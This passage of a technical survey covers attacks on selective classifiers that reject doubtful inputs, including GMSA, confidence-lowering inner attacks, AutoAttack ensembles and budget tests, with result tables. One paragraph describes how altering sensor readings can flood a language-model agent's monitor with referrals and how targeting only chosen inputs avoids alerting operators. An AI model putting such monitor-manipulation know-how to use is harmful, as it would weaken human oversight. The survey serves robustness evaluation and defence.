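2. Alter the test images, within the budget, to raise the loss on all the networks trained so far.
3. Train a new network on the altered images and measure the damage.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then submit the set of images that did the most damage to the network trained on it.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (2021) gives the same two ways to combine the networks in step 2. GMSA-AVG maximises the average loss over them, and GMSA-MIN maximises the lowest. Suppose one altered image has losses of 3.0, 2.5 and 0.1 on three networks and another has 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2. GMSA-AVG selects the first, with an average of 1.87 against 1.30, while GMSA-MIN selects the second, because the first barely affects the third network.

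Palumbo and colleagues run ten rounds of this loop with L_REJ in place of cross-entropy. They also let the attacker leave some images clean. The defender sees only one version of each test image, and a rejection counts as an error only if that version is clean. The attacker submits the clean image if the earlier networks reject or misclassify it more often than they accept and misclassify the altered one.

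The table gives TLDR's robust accuracy under each attack. In the first three rows, the attacker targets a substitute network and submits the resulting images to the real defence.

| Attack on TLDR | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on cross-entropy | 99.1% | 79.4% |
| PGD on L_REJ | 98.8% | 78.1% |
| AutoAttack | 98.9% | 75.6% |
| GMSA on cross-entropy | 98.8% | 85.3% |
| GMSA on L_REJ | 97.2% | 73.9% |

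Simulating the retraining did not help on CIFAR-10 without the right loss. GMSA was the weakest attack with cross-entropy and the strongest with L_REJ. AutoAttack was the second strongest, although it had been the weakest attack on the fixed network.

Neither of the two ways of combining the networks, GMSA-MIN and GMSA-AVG, always gave the stronger attack. On CIFAR-10, GMSA-MIN was slightly stronger against the full defence, reducing accuracy to 73.9%, compared with 74.4% for GMSA-AVG. With the rejection check removed, GMSA-AVG was far stronger, reducing accuracy to 51.6%, compared with 60.1% for GMSA-MIN. Palumbo and colleagues therefore report the stronger attack for each defence.

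The 73.9% was the main CIFAR-10 result in 2023, from a small network, ResNet-20. The ICML version keeps that figure and adds a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, which reaches 81.6% on CIFAR-10 and 57.9% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The paper compares the 81.6% with 71.1% for the best earlier defence without rejection or retraining. That comparison favours TLDR, because the earlier defence had to classify every altered image correctly, while TLDR could reject some without penalty. TLDR rejected 11.1% of the images, so it classified at least 70.5% correctly.

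The small network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also depends mostly on the rejection check. It was 51.6% without the check and 72.5% with the check but without the training term for test images, which is only 1.4 points below the full defence.

Some of the remaining robustness probably comes from hiding the final weights. Accuracy was 72.5% for networks that the attacker could reach only through GMSA, compared with 63.4% when the attacker had direct access to an adversarially trained network with a rejection check.

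The same loop can attack other rejection rules if the tester changes the loss. Rejectron, a transductive defence by Goldwasser and colleagues, trains a second network to tell test images from training images and rejects those it classifies as test images. Palumbo and colleagues attacked it by maximising the classifier's cross-entropy on the true class plus a multiple of the second network's cross-entropy on the "test image" class. This reduced robust accuracy to 72.1% on MNIST and 14.5% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure is for the setting with the highest robust accuracy, which in effect switched rejection off, and accuracy was close to zero with the other settings.

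## Inner attacks, which force a rejection by a small change

An inner attack succeeds if it finds any image within αε of the original that the classifier rejects, even if the base model labels that image correctly. At α = 0, the only image to check is the clean one, so no search is needed.

Security researchers distinguish attacks on a system's integrity, which corrupt its output, from attacks on its availability, which stop it from doing its job. Inner attacks target availability, while outer attacks target integrity. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller et al., 2024) gives the example of a hospital system that asks for more tests whenever a model is unsure of a diagnosis. An attacker who makes the model unsure about every patient can overload the hospital without causing any wrong diagnoses.

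*ConfGuard* (2026) measures this kind of harm for a monitor of a language-model agent used in machine maintenance. The monitor refers a case to human planners when the sensor readings look too unusual. An attacker who altered the readings could make it refer 96.1% of cases in one setting and 98.8% in another. *ConfGuard* calls this attack "loud" because a sudden rise in rejections alerts the operator. However, an attacker who targets only a few chosen inputs would not cause such a rise.

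### Lowering confidence

For classifiers with a confidence threshold, Chen and colleagues use the low-confidence inner attack (LCIA). It searches for

x′ = the z within αε of x that maximises −log h_max(z),

where h_max(z) is the network's confidence, the highest of its class probabilities. There is no target class, so one search is enough.

The usual cross-entropy loss would be a poor substitute. In the dog example, the image altered to look like a frog has a loss of 1.21, while the image that the network still labels "dog", with a confidence of 0.37, has a loss of 1.00. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would choose the first image, but a threshold of 0.5 rejects only the second.

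If the threshold is above one half, forcing a rejection is never harder than changing the base model's answer. As the image moves from one class to another, it passes through a point where the two leading classes are tied. Confidence there is at most one half, so the classifier rejects the image.

Ties are also where the maximum is awkward to work with, because its gradient switches abruptly from one class to another. Chen and colleagues therefore replace the largest logit with a smooth approximation, the log-sum-exp function:

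max(s₁, …, s_K) ≈ (1/τ) · log(e^(τs₁) + … + e^(τs_K)).

For the doubtful dog image, with logits of 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9, this gives 2.10 when τ = 1, 1.14 when τ = 10 and 1.10 when τ = 100. The error is at most (log K)/τ. Chen and colleagues use τ = 100, so with ten classes the error is at most 0.023.

The logarithm of a softmax probability is the class's logit minus the log-sum-exp of all the logits at τ = 1. The attack therefore maximises

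log(Σ e^(s_i)) − (1/τ) · log(Σ e^(τs_i)).

For the doubtful dog, this is 2.10 − 1.10 = 1.00, which corresponds to a confidence of e^(−1.00) = 0.37. A small τ would ruin the attack, because at τ = 1 the two terms cancel and the objective is zero for every image.

The smoothing has an effect only when the largest logits are very close. With logits of 1.05 for dog, 1.04 for frog and 0.9 for ship, the gradient of the exact maximum depends on the dog logit alone. The gradient of the smooth version puts 73% of its weight on dog and 27% on frog, so the search pushes both down instead of alternating between them.

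### Inner attacks on RCD and ATRR

For RCD, the inner attack maximises the log-probability of the extra rejection class. On all three datasets, this attack added nothing to the outer attacks. RCD's total robust loss at the training budget is 0.135 on MNIST, 0.662 on SVHN and 0.533 on CIFAR-10, whether the loss for rejecting an altered image is zero or follows the linear ramp. RCD also rejected few or no clean images, so these networks seem to have made little use of the rejection class. But a weak inner attack would produce the same figures, and Chen and colleagues ran only this one on RCD.

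For ATRR, which multiplies confidence by the score A(z) from an additional network, the inner attack maximises

−log A(z) − log h_max(z),

with the same smoothing of the maximum. The attacker can lower either factor. An image with a confidence of 0.66 and a score of 1 passes a threshold of 0.5, but lowering the score to 0.7 brings the product down to 0.46, even if the classifier's own output does not change.

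The SVHN results are consistent with this second route making rejections easier to force. Moving from free rejection to the linear ramp raises ATRR's total robust loss from 0.552 to 0.587. For an adversarially trained network with an ordinary confidence threshold, the loss rises only from 0.539 to 0.545.

### Three attacks on CPR

CPR rejects an image z when the base model gives different answers at z and at T(z), the nearby image that CPR's own search finds. Chen and colleagues attack it in three ways:

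- LCIA, as above, lowers confidence at z. If the base model is already unsure there, CPR's search will probably change its answer.
- The consistent low-confidence inner attack (CLCIA) lowers confidence at both points, maximising −log h_max(z) − log h_max(T(z)).
- The prediction-disagreement inner attack (PDIA) maximises log h_j(z) − log h_j(T(z)) for each class j, including the true one, and keeps the candidate with the highest value. It looks for an image where class j is likely at z but unlikely at T(z).

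CLCIA and PDIA need BPDA to get a gradient through T(z). They also run CPR's search at every step, and PDIA does so for ten classes. On CIFAR-10, PDIA therefore needs about 120 times as many passes through the network as LCIA.

The table uses the invented example from the previous section, which has two classes, a straight boundary and a consistency radius of 2 units. Here z starts on the dog side and moves towards the boundary.

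| Distance from z to the boundary | Dog probability at z | Dog probability at T(z) | LCIA | CLCIA | PDIA (dog) | CPR's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.12 | dog |
| 2.1 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.37 | dog |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0.50 | reject |
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.61 | reject |

The values of LCIA and PDIA rise steadily as z approaches the boundary. CLCIA gives a higher value at 2.1 units, where CPR still predicts "dog", than at 1 unit, where it rejects. Once T(z) has crossed the boundary, lowering the confidence at T(z) means moving it back toward the boundary, so the search may stay near the point where CPR starts to reject.

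PDIA has a different weakness. The ratio it maximises can be large for a class that the classifier predicts at neither z nor T(z). Suppose the probability of "ship" is 0.01 at z and 0.0001 at T(z), while "dog" leads at both with 0.98 and 0.70. The objective is 4.6 for ship and 0.34 for dog. CPR accepts this ship candidate, but the selection rule would keep it over a dog candidate that CPR rejects, where the probability of dog drops from 0.60 to 0.40. As with the outer attacks, running CPR on every candidate would avoid the problem.

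### How CPR held up

Chen and colleagues compared the three attacks at α = 1, where a rejection anywhere in the budget counts as an error. They kept the full set of outer attacks and added one inner attack at a time. The table shows the share of test images that survived, with the base model's robust accuracy without rejection for comparison.

| Dataset and base model | Base model alone | CPR, outer attacks only | With LCIA | With CLCIA | With PDIA |
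|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial training | 84.7% | 96.1% | 50.9% | 12.3% | 65.8% |
| MNIST, TRADES | 89.3% | 95.8% | 7.6% | 5.1% | 0.4% |
| SVHN, adversarial training | 45.1% | 55.8% | 42.6% | 49.4% | 43.9% |
| SVHN, TRADES | 52.0% | 62.0% | 51.0% | 56.1% | 54.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 47.6% | 56.7% | 44.4% | 48.3% | 48.5% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 48.7% | 57.1% | 45.9% | 51.1% | 53.1% |

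LCIA needs the least computation of the attacks and is the strongest on SVHN and CIFAR-10. It brings CPR to between 1.0 and 3.2 percentage points below its base model. With either of the other attacks alone, CPR would have appeared to beat the base model on CIFAR-10 even when every rejection counts as an error.

On MNIST the ranking depends on the base model. PDIA is the weakest attack on the adversarially trained network and the strongest on the TRADES network. Chen and colleagues do not explain this. One possible explanation is that these networks stay very confident until close to a class boundary, so confidence at z is a poor indicator of where the boundary is. CLCIA and PDIA also use the output at T(z), which can be 25 brightness levels away from z.

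The shift rule explains why CPR fails on MNIST but loses little robustness on the other datasets. To force a rejection at distance d, the attacker needs a class boundary within d plus the consistency radius. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, the added radius extends the attacker's reach from 8 brightness levels to 9.4. On MNIST, it extends the reach from 0.3 to 0.4, and at 0.4 attacks succeed against both base models on every test image. An attacker could therefore make an exact consistency check reject every MNIST image that the base model classifies correctly.

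For the 12.3% of images that survived on the adversarially trained network, either CPR's approximate check must have missed the nearby change of answer or the inner attacks must have failed. A tester could investigate by starting from the misclassified inputs that an ordinary attack finds at 0.4, moving back towards the original image, and running CPR at points within 0.3 of that image.

The collapse also happens only with large changes. At α = 0.2, the attacker may change each MNIST pixel value by 0.06 and needs a boundary within 0.16. CPR on the adversarially trained network still withstands the attack on 95.7% of images, almost the same as the 96.1% at α = 0.

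### CCAT's rejection of tiny changes

CCAT fails at the other end of the curve, where tiny changes made it reject 99.3% of MNIST images. The table shows its total robust loss at the training budgets as rejections count toward that loss over a growing share of the budget.

| Rejections count up to | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 0.168 | 0.547 | 0.723 |
| 1% of the budget | 0.172 | 0.629 | 0.729 |
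| 5% of the budget | 0.926 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 10% of the budget | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On MNIST, 5% of the budget is 3.8 brightness levels. An adversarially trained network with a confidence threshold uses the same rejection rule as CCAT and was tested with the same inner attack, but its loss over the first three rows rises only from 0.084 to 0.085. The difference must come from how Stutz and colleagues trained CCAT to give low confidence on altered images.

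The SVHN and CIFAR-10 figures need more careful interpretation because the changes in the table are all too small to save in an ordinary image file. CCAT probably also rejects many images altered by one full brightness level, but Chen and colleagues did not restrict their attacks to whole levels.

### Other attacks that provoke rejection

The inner attack most closely resembles the degradation attack that Leino et al. (2022) describe in *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks*. It targets networks that accept an input only if the prediction is the same everywhere within some radius. They argue that any such defence is too cautious, because it also flags inputs that agree with every valid input nearby. Suppose the budget and the radius are both 8 levels and an image lies 12 levels from a class boundary. No permitted change can alter its class, but a change of just over 4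 levels brings it within 8 levels of the boundary, so the check fails. CPR has the same weakness, but to a lesser extent when its radius is small.

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) introduces the Attack on Confidence Estimation (ACE), which is meant to go unnoticed and so leaves every predicted label unchanged. It takes one gradient step that lowers confidence if the prediction is right and raises it if the prediction is wrong. If the label changes, ACE halves the step and tries again, up to 15 times.

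They tested it on SelectiveNet, a network with a separate output that decides which images to reject. One version accepted 77.8% of CIFAR-10 images and got 0.67% of those wrong. After changes of at most 0.005, about 1.3 brightness levels, the error rate among accepted images was 7.72%, with the same share accepted. Attacking the softmax confidence instead of the rejection output raised the error rate to 8.29%, even though the rejection output still decided which images to reject.

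ACE is designed to spoil the ranking of right and wrong answers, so Galil and El-Yaniv kept the share of accepted images fixed. An inner attack is meant to push each image past a fixed threshold, whether or not its label changes. The half of ACE that raises confidence in wrong answers would also add nothing to Chen and colleagues' measure, which already counts an image as lost if the classifier misclassifies or rejects the clean version.

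In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of attack to models that answer questions about images in free text. They allowed changes of 8/255, saved each altered image with whole-number brightness levels and required the model's full answer to stay identical. They tested seven confidence measures on four models and three sets of questions. In 83 of the 84 combinations, wrong answers had higher confidence than right ones more often than not after the attack.

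They also simulated a filter that accepted 10% of wrong answers on clean images. In the worst case, the attack made the filter accept 84.8% of the wrong answers it had rejected. On one model and question set, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, accuracy among accepted answers fell from 74.4% to 18.2%, well below the 50% that accepting every answer would give.

The attacker in these tests knew which answers were correct. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also tried an attacker who didn't know this and who lowered high confidence and raised low confidence. For the two measures they could test this way, the ranking was still worse than chance, though by less.

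### Does adversarial training help?

Ledda and colleagues study an attacker who makes a model unsure about every image, right or wrong, and so needs no labels. Their under-confidence attack pushes the output towards equal probabilities for all classes by minimising

−(1/K) · Σ log h_k(z).

Lowering this value does not always lower the highest probability. Probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 give a value of 1.30, while 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20 give 1.20. The under-confidence attack therefore selects the second set, but a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 rejects only the first. LCIA would select the first set.

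They argue that adversarial training protects against such attacks without any special defence. With two classes, a model is most uncertain exactly at the class boundary, so the attacker can reach maximum uncertainty on fewer images when the network keeps more of them away from the boundary. They support this with tests on 23 adversarially trained models from RobustBench. However, the attacker can force a rejection without reaching maximum uncertainty. With a rejection threshold of 0.8, confidence only has to fall below 0.8, which can happen well before the boundary.

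Other results are less encouraging. Galil and El-Yaniv found that an adversarially trained model was not much more resistant to ACE, and *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) warns that gains in robust accuracy can come with a worse ranking of uncertain predictions. These findings can be compatible because adversarial training makes a network less confident overall. Its right and wrong answers may therefore be closer together in confidence, and a smaller shift could then reverse their order.

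For forced rejections, the evidence from Chen and colleagues favours Ledda's position. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network with a confidence threshold has a total robust loss of 0.500 when rejecting altered images adds no loss, and 0.515 under the linear ramp. The outer attacks had already succeeded on half the images, and the inner attack could force few rejections among the rest with small changes.

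## Combining attacks and counting the worst case for each input

How testers combine the results of several attacks can change the measured robustness as much as the choice of attacks does.

### Two ways to count

Write s_a(x) = 1 if the input x survives attack a, and 0 if the attack succeeds. A tester who reports only the strongest attack computes

min over attacks a of [ average over inputs x of s_a(x) ].

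Counting the worst case for each input puts the minimum inside the average:

average over inputs x of [ min over attacks a of s_a(x) ].

This figure can never be the higher of the two, because an input now has to survive every attack. Take ten inputs, all classified correctly when clean, and three outer attacks:

| Attacks | Inputs lost | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 60% |
| B | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 60% |
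| C | 1, 7 | 80% |
| A, B and C | 1 to 7 | 30% |
| A, B, C and an inner attack that breaks 2 and 8 | 1 to 8 | 20% |

The strongest single attack gives 60%, while the three together give 30%. Only C breaks input 7, even though C looks weak. A breaks twice as many inputs as C but adds no more to the total, because input 2 is the only one it breaks that B and C both miss. With the inner attack included, the tester could drop A and still get 20%.

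The per-input count describes a realistic white-box attacker, who can try every attack on a private copy of the classifier and use whichever works.

*New CleverHans Feature* (2018), which introduced the per-input count to a software library of attacks, shows how misleading it can be to report only the strongest single attack. If each of 100 attacks breaks a different 1% of the inputs, robust accuracy is 99% against any one attack but 0% against all of them together. Carlini and colleagues also recommend the per-input count, although they note that the strongest attack alone often gives nearly the same result in practice. They add that the count shows which defence is more robust in the common case where defence 1 does better against attack X and defence 2 does better against attack Y.

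### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack, which has become the standard ensemble for classifiers that always answer. It has four members:

- APGD on the cross-entropy loss. APGD is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress at fixed points. If fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stalled, it halves the step and returns to the best image so far.
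- APGD on a targeted loss called the difference of logits ratio (DLR), run once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label, again with nine target classes.
- Square Attack, a black-box random search that tries up to 5,000 altered images and uses no gradients.

The DLR loss corrects a weakness of cross-entropy. Multiplying all of a network's logits by ten changes none of its answers, but in the earlier dog example it raises the probability of "dog" from 0.66 to 0.99995. The gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks with the gap between that probability and 1. PGD under ℓ∞ uses only the gradient's signs, so it can cope with tiny values, but with large enough logits the computer rounds them to zero and the search has no direction. The untargeted form of the DLR loss is

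(largest wrong logit − true logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit).

For the dog, with logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, this is −1.0/1.9 = −0.53, and multiplying the logits by ten does not change it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. For 13 models, it was more than 10 percentage points lower. The table shows two models by Mądry and colleagues and one each by Atzmon and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues, and Wang and Zhang. One of these models classifies MNIST images, and the rest classify CIFAR-10 images.

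| Model | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Mądry, MNIST | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |
| Atzmon | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Xiao | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Wang and Zhang | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |

Croce and Hein give two reasons for using diverse attacks. Some attacks fail badly on some models, and attacks with similar success rates may break different images. Their results suggest that the first reason matters far more. On the 46 models in their main table, combining the four attacks never brought measured robustness more than 2.2 points below the best single attack's result. But the best attack varied by model, and relying on one attack could have overstated robustness by up to 89 points with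 cross-entropy, 70 with Square and 59 with FAB. FAB broke no images on Xiao's model. DLR was the safest choice, never more than 12 points behind the best.

AutoAttack is still the standard tool of the RobustBench leaderboard, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the same four attacks in AutoAttack.

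### What AutoAttack misses when a classifier can reject

AutoAttack does not account for rejection, and several of its attacks tend to produce images that a selective classifier would reject. FAB, for example, returns points on or very near a class boundary. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) also cites earlier criticism that AutoAttack's changes are easy to detect.

A less obvious problem with the DLR loss is that it ignores the scale of the logits, and therefore much of what determines confidence. The version of the dog that looks like a frog has logits of 1.2, 1.9 and 0.1, a DLR loss of 0.7/1.8 = 0.39 and a confidence of 0.60. An image with logits three times as large has the same loss but a confidence of 0.89. A classifier with a threshold of 0.8 rejects the first image and accepts the second, but the attack ranks them equally. The targeted DLR loss has the same problem.

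AutoAttack also runs its members one after another, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. In the ten-input example, A would run on ten inputs, B on six and C on four, for 20 runs instead of 30. But if the tester judges success by the base model's label, later members skip every image whose label has changed, even if the selective classifier would reject it.

RobustBench does not accept every kind of defence for its standard test. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, exclude three kinds of classifier:

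- those whose gradients are generally zero, for example because they round pixel values
- those that use randomness when classifying an image
- those that run an optimisation loop on every input.

They argue that these defences often make gradient-based attacks harder without adding much robustness, and that no standard attack works reliably on all of them. CPR breaks the last rule because it runs PGD on every image it receives. A plain confidence threshold breaks none of the three rules, but it would get no credit for rejecting an attacked image under the leaderboard's definition of robust accuracy.

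Even for eligible models, AutoAttack now prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level the gradient-based attacks reached. Xiao's model prompted this warning, because its accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one.

### Letting an algorithm choose the attacks

Croce and Hein chose AutoAttack's members by hand. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) presents AutoAE, an algorithm that chooses an ensemble's attacks automatically. AutoAE starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds the combination of attack and step count that breaks the most additional images per step. It stops when no addition would break more images or when the next addition would exceed a limit on total steps.

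Suppose A and B each take 100 steps in the ten-input example and C takes 25. AutoAE picks C first, because breaking two inputs in 25 steps is a better rate than breaking four in 100. B would now add four inputs and A only three, so AutoAE picks B next. A would then add only input 2. With a limit of 125 steps, AutoAE stops at C and B, which leave 40% of the inputs unbroken.

Attack A's contribution has shrunk from four inputs to three and then to one. An attack never adds more to a larger ensemble than to a smaller one contained in it. Liu and colleagues use this property to prove that AutoAE breaks at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the number of images that the best possible ensemble would break with the same attacks and total steps. The guarantee applies only to the model and images that AutoAE used to build its ensemble.

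AutoAE used fairly weak models to build one ensemble for ℓ∞ and one for ℓ2 from a pool of 11 attacks, with at most 1,000 steps per ensemble. On 45 leading defences from RobustBench, these ensembles gave a robust accuracy at least as low as any earlier ensemble's in 44 cases, and the lowest yet recorded in 29. The improvements were tiny, and the main benefit is that the ensembles need less computation. On the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞, AutoAE's figures are 0.01 to 0.09 percentage points below AutoAttack's, or one to nine images out of 10,000.

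In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) use a similar algorithm with attacks that look for the smallest change that alters the label. For each image they keep the smallest change that any attack finds, as *AttackBench* (2024) did to define the best attainable result. These smallest changes give robust accuracy for every perturbation budget at once. They selected ensembles on 17 models and tested them on 13 others, with limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes through the network per image.

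An attack's score measures how closely its whole curve matches that of the full pool, with 100% being a perfect match. At the highest limit, the adaptive ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 models under ℓ2 and 10 of the 13 under ℓ∞. There was little room for improvement under ℓ∞, where AutoAttack already scored between 98.3% and 99.7%.

Neither algorithm takes rejection into account, but a tester could adapt both. AutoAE's guarantee depends only on counting each image once, so it would still hold if success meant "accepted and misclassified". The approach of Scionis and colleagues suits inner attacks particularly well, because one search for the smallest change that forces a rejection gives the result for every α. For outer attacks, it would need a new definition of success, because it would otherwise keep returning images next to a class boundary.

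### The ensembles for each rejection rule

Chen and colleagues ran AutoAttack on every defence and added attacks designed for its rejection rule:

| Defence | Outer attacks | Inner attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold, CCAT | AutoAttack, HCMOA | LCIA |
| RCD | AutoAttack, RCD's own outer attack | RCD's own inner attack |
| ATRR | AutoAttack, ATRR's own outer attack | ATRR's own inner attack |
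| CPR | AutoAttack, HCMOA, CHCMOA | LCIA, CLCIA, PDIA |

All of these attacks except AutoAttack use PGD with momentum (each step keeps part of the previous one) for 200 iterations. They start once from the unaltered image and five times from random points. Each attack runs with three step sizes: 0.1, 0.01 and 0.005 on MNIST, and 0.01, 0.005 and 0.001 on SVHN and CIFAR-10. It counts as successful on an image if it succeeds with any of the three.

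These settings require a lot of computation. With six starts, three step sizes and 200 iterations, an outer attack takes 3,600 steps for each of nine target classes, or 32,400 steps per image. On CIFAR-10, each CHCMOA step takes 12 backward passes because it includes CPR's own search. The table estimates the number of backward passes each attack needs for one CIFAR-10 image. Each attack also needs about as many forward passes.

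| Attack | Target classes | Steps | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCMOA | 9 | 32,400 | 32,400 |
| CHCMOA | 9 | 32,400 | 388,800 |
| LCIA, at one value of α | none | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| CLCIA, at one value of α | none | 3,600 | 43,200 |
| PDIA, at one value of α | 10 | 36,000 | 432,000 |

On MNIST, where CPR's search is twice as long, CHCMOA needs about 713,000 backward passes per image. The gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack take about 1,900 steps in total on an image if none of them succeeds.

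Testers can save much of this computation without weakening the result. They can run the fast attacks first and the slow ones only on the images that survive, as long as they use the selective classifier's output to determine survival. A rejection found at a small α also counts at every larger α, so testers need not rerun the inner attacks on that image.

A little extra computation could also make the attacks stronger. For each step size, Chen and colleagues keep only the candidate with the highest objective value, so they run the selective classifier on only three of the 162 best images from CHCMOA's separate runs. As the earlier examples showed, the candidate with the highest value is not always a successful attack. Running CPR on all 162 images would add less than 1% to the computation.

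### What each outer attack contributed

Chen and colleagues also ran each outer attack on CPR separately. The table shows robust accuracy with detection at the training budgets. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Dataset and base model | AutoAttack | HCMOA | CHCMOA | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial training | 97.6% | 97.8% | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| MNIST, TRADES | 98.1% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 95.8% |
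| SVHN, adversarial training | 64.2% | 57.5% | 56.7% | 55.8% |
| SVHN, TRADES | 71.1% | 63.4% | 62.9% | 62.0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 60.7% | 57.5% | 57.4% | 56.7% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 61.5% | 57.4% | 57.2% | 57.1% |

Designing attacks for a classifier that can reject accounts for most of the improvement over AutoAttack, and combining them adds little. On SVHN with the TRADES base model, replacing AutoAttack with CHCMOA lowers measured robustness by 8.2 points, and using all three attacks lowers it by another 0.9. With adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the drops are 3.3 and 0.7 points. Chen and colleagues attacked 1,000 images, so the 0.7-point drop represents seven images that CHCMOA missed and another attack broke.

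HCMOA does almost as well as CHCMOA on SVHN and CIFAR-10 with a twelfth of the computation. On MNIST, HCMOA is slightly weaker than AutoAttack, and only CHCMOA makes a difference. This is probably because CPR's larger radius on MNIST makes confidence at the image itself a less reliable predictor of whether the answer will pass the check.

Many tests of new detectors still rely on a single adaptive objective. Zhou and colleagues give the classifier's loss and the detector's score equal weight in their attack on USAD. They could have repeated the attack with several weights and counted the worst result. *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers detectors from one network to another, attacks the classifier and the detector jointly only in its final evaluation.

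### Attacks that fail for the same reason

A large ensemble adds little if its attacks share a weakness. If inputs 8, 9 and 10 in the example survive only because A, B and C all follow the same misleading gradient, running more attacks of that kind will leave the result at 30%. The tester might then take the unchanged result as a sign that 30% is correct. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) notes more generally that it is unclear how much subtle failures affect the attacks in ensembles.

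The attacks on CPR have a lot in common. HCMOA, CHCMOA and all three inner attacks use the same optimiser, starting points and step sizes. CHCMOA, CLCIA and PDIA also share the BPDA approximation. If that approximation gave the wrong gradient direction on some images, all three attacks could fail on them. Square Attack is the only member of the ensemble that uses no gradients, and it doesn't account for rejection.

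A random search on CHCMOA's objective would be a useful addition. It would need only the objective's value, so it could run CPR exactly, without the approximation. It would probably be weaker overall, but if it broke images that CHCMOA had missed, the tester would know that something was wrong with the gradients.

### Comparing defences that faced different ensembles

CPR, the method Chen and colleagues proposed, faced three outer and three inner attacks, while every other defence faced two outer attacks and one inner attack. An additional attack can only lower a defence's measured robustness, so the difference works against CPR.

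The extra outer attack has little effect. With adversarial training on CIFAR-10, CPR's score is 57.5% under HCMOA alone and 56.7% under the full ensemble, so leaving out CHCMOA would have raised CPR's score by at most 0.8 points. The extra inner attacks can matter more, as PDIA did on MNIST with the TRADES base model.

The number of attacks is a poor measure of how hard a test is. An attacker can differentiate a confidence threshold exactly but has to approximate CPR's search. Two attacks may therefore estimate the true robustness of a confidence threshold more closely than three estimate CPR's, and the comparison would then favour CPR. Giving every defence the same attacks would not fix this, because CHCMOA has no use against a classifier without a consistency check. It is fairer to keep strengthening the attacks on each defence until further effort stops lowering its score, and to report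 how much the last additions changed that score.

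## Perturbation budgets seen and unseen in training

A defence's score depends on both how good the attacks are and how much the attacker may change an image. Most of the results so far use the budget that the developers used in training, but a real attacker has no reason to stay within it. Chen and colleagues therefore tested every defence at two budgets.

| Dataset | Seen budget | Unseen budget |
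|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 (76.5 brightness levels) | 0.4 (102 levels) |
| SVHN and CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (8 levels) | 16/255 (16 levels) |

Only the attacker's perturbation budget changes between the two tests; the network, rejection threshold and consistency radius stay the same. The larger budget is called "unseen" because the defence was not trained against it. Each attack still has full knowledge of the defence and searches the whole of the larger budget.

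### Three meanings of "unseen attack"

Researchers also use "unseen attack" for two other kinds of test, so results under that name are often not comparable. The phrase can mean:

- a larger budget, as in the tests by Chen and colleagues
- a new search procedure within the same budget, such as APGD against a defence trained with PGD
- a new distance measure, such as an ℓ2 attack on a defence trained under ℓ∞.

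A perfect search procedure would find an adversarial example whenever one existed within the budget, so replacing it with another perfect procedure would make no difference. If two procedures have different success rates under the same budget, at least one of them is missing adversarial examples. A larger budget, by contrast, lets the attacker use images that training never covered. A new distance measure can do the same, depending on the size of the budget under each distance.

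### Results at both budgets

The table shows robust accuracy with detection, where rejecting an altered image does not count as an error. In each cell, the first figure is for the budget seen in training and the second is for the unseen one.

| Defence | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no rejection | 84.7% → 0% | 45.1% → 11.7% | 47.6% → 10.8% |
| Adversarial training, confidence threshold | 91.6% → 0% | 46.1% → 11.8% | 50.0% → 10.5% |
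| TRADES, confidence threshold | 94.0% → 0% | 52.9% → 12.6% | 50.0% → 15.1% |
| CCAT | 83.2% → 75.5% | 45.3% → 5.5% | 27.7% → 8.8% |
| RCD | 86.5% → 0% | 33.8% → 9.7% | 46.7% → 9.5% |
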